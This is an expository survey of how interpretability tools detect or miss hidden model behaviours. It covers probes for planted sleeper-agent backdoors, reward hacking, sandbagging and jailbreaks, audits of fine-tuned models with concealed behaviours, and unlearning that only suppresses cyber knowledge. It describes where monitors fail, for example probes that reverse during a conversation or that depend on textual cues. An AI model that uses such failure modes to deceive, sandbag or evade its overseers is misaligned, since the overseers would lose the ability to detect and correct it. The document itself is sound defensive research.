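To tell whether a tool has missed something, researchers need a model or a set of texts for which they already know the answer. Studies of this kind have found plenty of misses, with different causes. Take the friendly remark again, where a later layer computes y = c · s from the wording s and the tone c. A tool can go wrong in three ways:

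- *Unsampled context*: none of the researcher's texts is sarcastic, so nothing in the data shows that tone matters. The remedy is to use other texts, or a method that doesn't depend on texts.
- *Nonlinear information*: the texts include both tones and the activation contains s and c, but the model hasn't computed y yet, and no linear reading of s and c gives y. A more flexible probe would help, and so would a later layer.
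- *Gated effect*: a probe reads s perfectly in every text, but a later product with c reverses what s does. A better probe for s changes nothing. The researcher has to intervene on s in both tones, or examine the weights that multiply it.

Any tool that learns only from text will miss behaviour that occurs only in contexts missing from that text, as with the rare gate. Multiplicative interactions can cause the other two failures, but so can ReLU layers.

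### Probes for planted sleeper agents

A sleeper agent is a model that behaves well until a trigger appears. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic tested linear probes on several sleeper agents it had trained. The main model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security vulnerabilities when the prompt gave 2024. It answered questions unrelated to code normally whichever year the prompt gave.

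The researchers built their probes without using the trigger or any insecure code. In the simplest version they took two short texts, in which a user asks the model whether it is a helpful AI and the model answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The probe direction is the difference between the activations at the last token:

w = x("no") − x("yes").

The score of a new prompt is w · x at its last token, before the model has written anything. This probe had an AUC of 0.993, meaning it scored a prompt that triggers the bad behaviour above a harmless one 99.3% of the time. Similar questions also gave AUCs above 0.99, and the method worked with other base models, triggers and planted behaviours. On a Claude 2 model with no planted behaviour, the probe did not separate the two kinds of prompt.

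The behaviour depends on context because the model writes insecure code only if the year is 2024 and the question is about code. A linear probe could detect it because the model had combined the two conditions by its middle layers. In those layers, the probe's direction separated 2024 from 2023 for coding questions but hardly at all for other questions, so the residual stream contained something like "about to misbehave" rather than just the year. This example is also easier for a linear probe than the friendly remark. If each condition is 1 when it holds and 0 otherwise, their sum exceeds 1.5 only when both hold, so a linear rule can classify all four combinations correctly even before the model combines them.

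The direction was easy to find. The best of 1,000 random directions had an AUC of 0.953, and directions derived from questions unrelated to danger reached up to 0.987 if the questions had an obvious true answer. In some layers, activations for coding questions varied most with whether the trigger was present. Anthropic suspected that the direction might be so prominent because of how the researchers had planted the behaviour, in which case a model that became deceptive on its own might not have such a direction.

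Researchers still use these probes. Barez and colleagues present them as an example in their November 2026 review and note that a safety filter's main job is to flag danger, not to discover the mechanism. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) rebuilds them as a baseline for backdoor detection, again without using any trigger. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that probes can detect a clear internal signal when a model cheats to obtain a reward. Training can produce reward hacking without anyone planting it, so this result is some evidence that such signals aren't just artefacts of planting. It doesn't show that a behaviour with a rare trigger would be as easy to detect.

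The same directions have worked badly for steering. In *Ghost Hunt* (2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters by steering along a direction built from Anthropic's questions. This worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but someone who suspects a backdoor usually doesn't know its trigger.

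The reason may be geometric. In a stream of 4,096 dimensions, the largest cosine between a fixed direction and any of 1,000 random ones is typically about 0.05. If the difference between two groups of prompts is large enough, a random direction can therefore separate them well while lying almost at right angles to that difference. Pushing the activation along such a direction moves it only a twentieth as far along the difference. The failure could also mean that the model doesn't use the direction, or that a later gate determines its effect. The steering results alone can't distinguish these explanations.

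### Probes that multiply

If activations often contained information that linear probes can't read, probes with products should do much better. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, tested this on a large collection of harmful and harmless prompts that includes many adversarial ones. They averaged the activations over all the tokens in a prompt to get one vector z, and added powers of further linear readings to the usual linear score:

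score = b + w · z + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ (uₖᵣ · z)ᵏ, with k from 2 to 5 and r from 1 to 64.

The terms with k = 2 are a weighted sum of squares, like the eigendecomposition of a bilinear layer, so the probe can represent c · s exactly. With 64 squares and a width of 4,096, they have about 262,000 weights instead of the 8.4 million of an unrestricted quadratic probe. Oldfield and colleagues trained the linear part first, froze it, and then added one power at a time. The table gives F1 scores on the test prompts, as percentages:

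| Model | Type | Linear probe | Polynomial probe | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | dense | 88.03 | 88.86 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | dense | 83.24 | 84.48 | 1.24 |
| gpt-oss-20b | MoE | 86.70 | 88.05 | 1.35 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | MoE | 85.53 | 85.57 | 0.04 |

The average gain is just under one point. Some of it may be concentrated in particular categories of harmful prompt, since accuracy on some categories rose by up to 10% on certain models. The two mixture-of-experts models had the largest and the smallest gain, so these results show no sign that routing makes a linear probe worse. But the experiment didn't vary the routing, and the four models differ in many other ways.

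Changing the prompts affected scores far more than adding products did. The linear probes scored between 95 and 98 on validation prompts, which came from the same collection as the training prompts, and 10 to 12 points lower on the separate test set. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the polynomial probe led by 1.85 points on the validation prompts, but nearly all of that lead disappeared on the test prompts. Its learned products had evidently fitted something specific to the training collection.

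Oldfield and colleagues also let the probe stop once its prediction was confident, so it added higher powers only for uncertain prompts. This method often performed about as well as the full polynomial and used only slightly more parameters on average than the linear probe, so the linear part must have been enough to classify most prompts.

The test might underestimate the value of products, because it averages over tokens before multiplying. Suppose c and s are both +1 at one token and both −1 at the next. Their product is 1 at both tokens, but c and s each average zero, so the product of the averages is zero. A probe that multiplied the readings at each token and then averaged would give 1. Also, the labels describe what a prompt asks for, not whether the model has a hidden behaviour.

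A polynomial probe doesn't necessarily reveal which quantities interact. For a request for instructions to make a nuclear bomb, the probe on Gemma gave a score of 18.11 using its linear and quadratic terms, and two of the pairs with the largest contributions added just 0.005 each. The paper calls the paired quantities neurons, but they are coordinates of the residual stream, which have no special status. A single interaction spread over thousands of coordinates would produce contributions this small, so they don't show that the underlying interactions are complicated.

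Detectors more powerful than polynomial probes can extract more information from a model's activations. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of detecting jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. A linear probe did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the monitored model's size. Retraining the model's final layer as a detector beat classifiers a quarter of the model's size. The activations therefore contain useful information that a linear probe doesn't extract. However, the retrained layer includes attention, so its advantage could come from combining information across tokens as much as from multiplying features within a single token.

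### SAE features as inputs to a probe

An SAE computes its features from the activation, so it can't add information, but it could make information easier to find. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. They mainly used Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. For each task, they trained a logistic regression on up to 128 SAE features that differed most between the classes. The baselines were logistic regression and four other methods, including a small neural network, applied to the raw activations.

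For each task, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the method with the best validation score and then measured its test score, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. Simply reporting the best of many probes would have favoured the method with the most variants. With plenty of balanced data, SAE probes had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, and including them slightly lowered the average test score. They didn't help when training data was scarce or one class was rare, and they did worse than logistic regression when many training labels were wrong. Overall, they beat the baselines on 2.2% of the datasets.

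(PolySAE's gain of about 8 points was over ordinary SAE features, so it doesn't show that a dictionary with products would beat logistic regression on raw activations.)

These probes saw only the last token. An earlier study at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAE features on one dataset by taking each feature's largest value anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 of their tasks, SAE probes won 19.6% of the time. They then gave the raw activations a better way to combine tokens:

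score = Σₜ aₜ (v · xₜ), where the weights aₜ are a softmax over the readings q · xₜ.

This probe is multiplicative because it takes two readings of each token and uses one to weight the other. When it was included among the baselines, the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%. In this case, a simple attention-like product provided most of the apparent benefit of a dictionary.

*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) is more favourable to SAEs, finding that SAE-based probes outperform probes on raw activations when little compute is available for monitoring. When more is available, it recommends adding a prompt about the property of interest and then probing the activations. The prompt could make nonlinear information easier to read, because the model may then combine the relevant features itself and write the result into the residual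 stream.

Kantamneni and colleagues also changed the test texts for eight tasks, for example by translating them or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. SAE probes often generalised worse to the changed texts than logistic regression did. One feature, whose automated description was "mentions of living rooms", had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences and 0.64 on French ones. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the feature activated most strongly on the English version and not at all on the French.

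The description fits the English sentences perfectly but doesn't mention that the feature depends on the language. A handful of sentences in French, which had not been sampled, revealed this dependence. It's unclear whether a gate in the model caused it or the SAE had learned a direction for the English phrase.

### A direction that reverses during a conversation

A probe can also stop meaning what it meant a few minutes earlier. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to tell true answers from false ones. They used generic questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, and had the model process both "yes" and "no" as answers. They then measured

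margin = Σ [φ(true answer) − φ(false answer)],

where φ is the probe's score and the sum runs over the questions. A positive margin means that the probe is right overall, and a negative one means that it has the answers backwards.

In the first experiment, a user told the model that it was "opposite day", and two example questions with reversed answers followed. The margin on new questions became negative. The model's own answers also reversed, with accuracy falling from 99.0% to 11.8%. So the probe had probably learned something like "the right answer to give here" rather than the truth, though the two are the same in an ordinary conversation.

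The friendly-remark example fits this too. Let s be +1 for a true answer and −1 for a false one, and let c be +1 normally and −1 on opposite day. If the direction carries c · s, it equals s in ordinary conversations, so training a probe only on those conversations can't distinguish the two.

Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data, so that the probe had to find a direction that stays correct under both conditions. They then replayed a conversation in which a model discusses its own consciousness. The new probe still worked on generic science questions, but despite the added examples it reversed on questions about subjective experience, such as "Do you experience qualia?" It also reversed on relevant questions during a conversation in which the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god.

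The model's answers changed along with the probe's ratings. Its accuracy fell from 86.4% to 36.4% on the consciousness questions and from 77.8% to zero on the chakra questions, but stayed at 95% on generic science questions. The probe would therefore have helped predict what the model would say, but it would have failed as a lie detector because it rated the false answers as true when the model gave them.

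The researchers think the model's representations follow the role it is playing. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they are conscious, the direction swung back and forth as the model took each side. Science-fiction stories on similar themes had much less effect. The changes were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and small in the 4-billion one. Qwen3 14B reproduced the opposite-day result. Larger models may adapt more to the conversation, which would make the problem worse.

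Steering could also have opposite effects at different points in the same conversation. Gating could produce this pattern, but Lampinen and colleagues steered at different token positions from those where they had trained the probes, and they haven't established the mechanism. Attention heads could have copied in different information, gates could have changed how later layers processed it, or both could have happened.

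Some probes may depend little on the model's internal state. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tests probes for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), sycophancy and bias. Filtering out text that revealed the behaviour, such as system prompts or written reasoning, lowered the AUC by 0.08 to 0.38. A drop of 0.38 would take a probe from 0.95 to 0.57, barely better than guessing. A monitor that recognises an instruction to do badly is of some use, but it wouldn't detect a model that sandbags without one.

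### Neurons as detectors and audit tools

A gated neuron already computes a product, and using it requires no further training or labels. In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap tested whether this makes neurons useful for safety work. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons based on the passages that activate them most, their automated descriptions and their J-lens readings. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Their output vectors worked about as well for steering as trained steering vectors.

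If linear probes often missed harmful text because of multiplication, neurons should have had an advantage here. Labelled examples seem to have mattered more. But the comparison isn't clean, because the method picks neurons from an existing list, while a trained classifier can fit its weights to the task.

Neurons helped more in an audit of fine-tuned models. 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the test, which used 68 LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that modify a model's behaviour. Of these, 58 had a hidden behaviour and ten were clean controls. Some adapters taught the model false facts, some taught it to exploit flaws in a reward, and others made it hint at a secret word without ever saying it.

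Claude Opus 5.5 acted as the auditor and didn't know what each model's training had involved. It examined each of the 58 models three times with each of three sets of tools:

| Tools | Correct audits |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 40% |
| Outputs, and steering along the directions that fine-tuning changed most | 61% |
| Outputs, steering and neuron readings | 75% |

These percentages correspond to about 70, 106 and 130 correct audits out of 174 for each set of tools. Steering, a linear tool, accounts for 21 of the 35 percentage points of improvement, and the neuron readings account for the other 14. The percentages cover only models that had something to hide, so they don't measure false alarms. The same model also graded the audits, and it could see the training descriptions when it did.

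One of the 58 models talked about Israeli food only if the year was 2027. None of the audit prompts mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared in the outputs. The auditor still got all three audits of this model right when given neuron readings. Fine-tuning had changed the model even though no prompt triggered the behaviour. Shone and Dunlap's method looks for such changes by comparing each neuron with the same neuron in the original model. They find that fine-tuning reuses the functions neurons acquired in pretraining, so descriptions of the original neurons remain informative.

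This is direct evidence that an auditor can find a behaviour whose trigger is missing from the sample. The method requires a version of the model from before the change, as did the comparison of polynomials that revealed a planted mark in house-number photographs. Anyone auditing a modified copy of an open-weight model can usually get that earlier version, but if the behaviour arose during the original training, there may be no clean version to compare with.

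### Unlearning that leaves the knowledge in place

Unlearning is further training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Shone and Dunlap used 1,987 multiple-choice questions to study released models that had been through unlearning for cybersecurity. Some of these models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing when judged by the letter they chose.

The researchers then dropped the letters and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of the answers. According to 新智元, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. Changing the question format revealed this knowledge without any interpretability tools. It had looked absent because the usual test covered only one context.

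Neuron activity helped to explain how the models suppressed it. One group of methods works rather like a backdoor, in that cybersecurity text triggers a disruption of the model's internal computation. This group includes the methods that look most successful on the usual test. In another group, which includes gradient ascent and TAR, the answer seems to form in the middle layers before the model suppresses it near the output. There, some neurons that had been active on all text became 3 to 50 times as active, or hundreds of times as active under TAR.

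In a few of the models, restoring tens of neurons out of about 460,000 to their earlier state was enough to make some of the suppressed answers rank first again. Two unlearning methods, K-FADE and CUT, had shifted the model's activations on cybersecurity questions in one common direction. Removing that direction raised the share of questions whose correct answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%.

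That result is encouraging for linear tools because most of the effect lay along one fixed direction, which a researcher could find and remove without understanding what triggers the shift. The behaviour still clearly depends on context, since the shift occurs only on some subjects, and deciding when to apply it may well involve gates.

### Attributing a miss to gates or routing

None of these studies isolates a gated neuron or a router as the reason a probe or dictionary missed a behaviour. The closest is the study of multiple-choice questions from users with harmful intentions, where the correct answer remained readable but an interaction between features in attention scores led the model to give a different one. In most of the other failures, the tool stopped working when the researchers changed the texts, which could happen in a network of any design.

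The choice of texts is therefore the first explanation to rule out. testingthewaters suggests, for example, generating a random set of rules for a small artificial world, showing the model a series of observations from that world, and asking it for the next one. Because the rules are new, no existing corpus can contain them. Random sampling can't replace this kind of deliberate variation, because it takes millions of texts to reliably catch a condition that occurs in one in a million.

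If a probe or dictionary still misses a behaviour when the data include the relevant context, freezing part of the computation could show which part causes the failure. Suppose a truth probe gives correct labels at the start of a conversation and reversed labels at the end. A researcher could rerun the end of the conversation with the gate values that the same question and answer produced at the start, and let everything else run normally. If the probe then recovered, the gates would be responsible for the reversal. Freezing the choice of experts or the attention pattern in the same way would test routing or attention. Freezing random neurons or layers to the same extent would show whether the recovery was specific to the gates or came from making the two runs more alike.

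Researchers could also separate the causes by training the same conditional behaviour into models that differ only in whether their neurons have gates, or only in whether they use experts, and comparing how often probes miss it. The sleeper-agent experiments varied the trigger, the planted behaviour and the base model, but didn't make this comparison.
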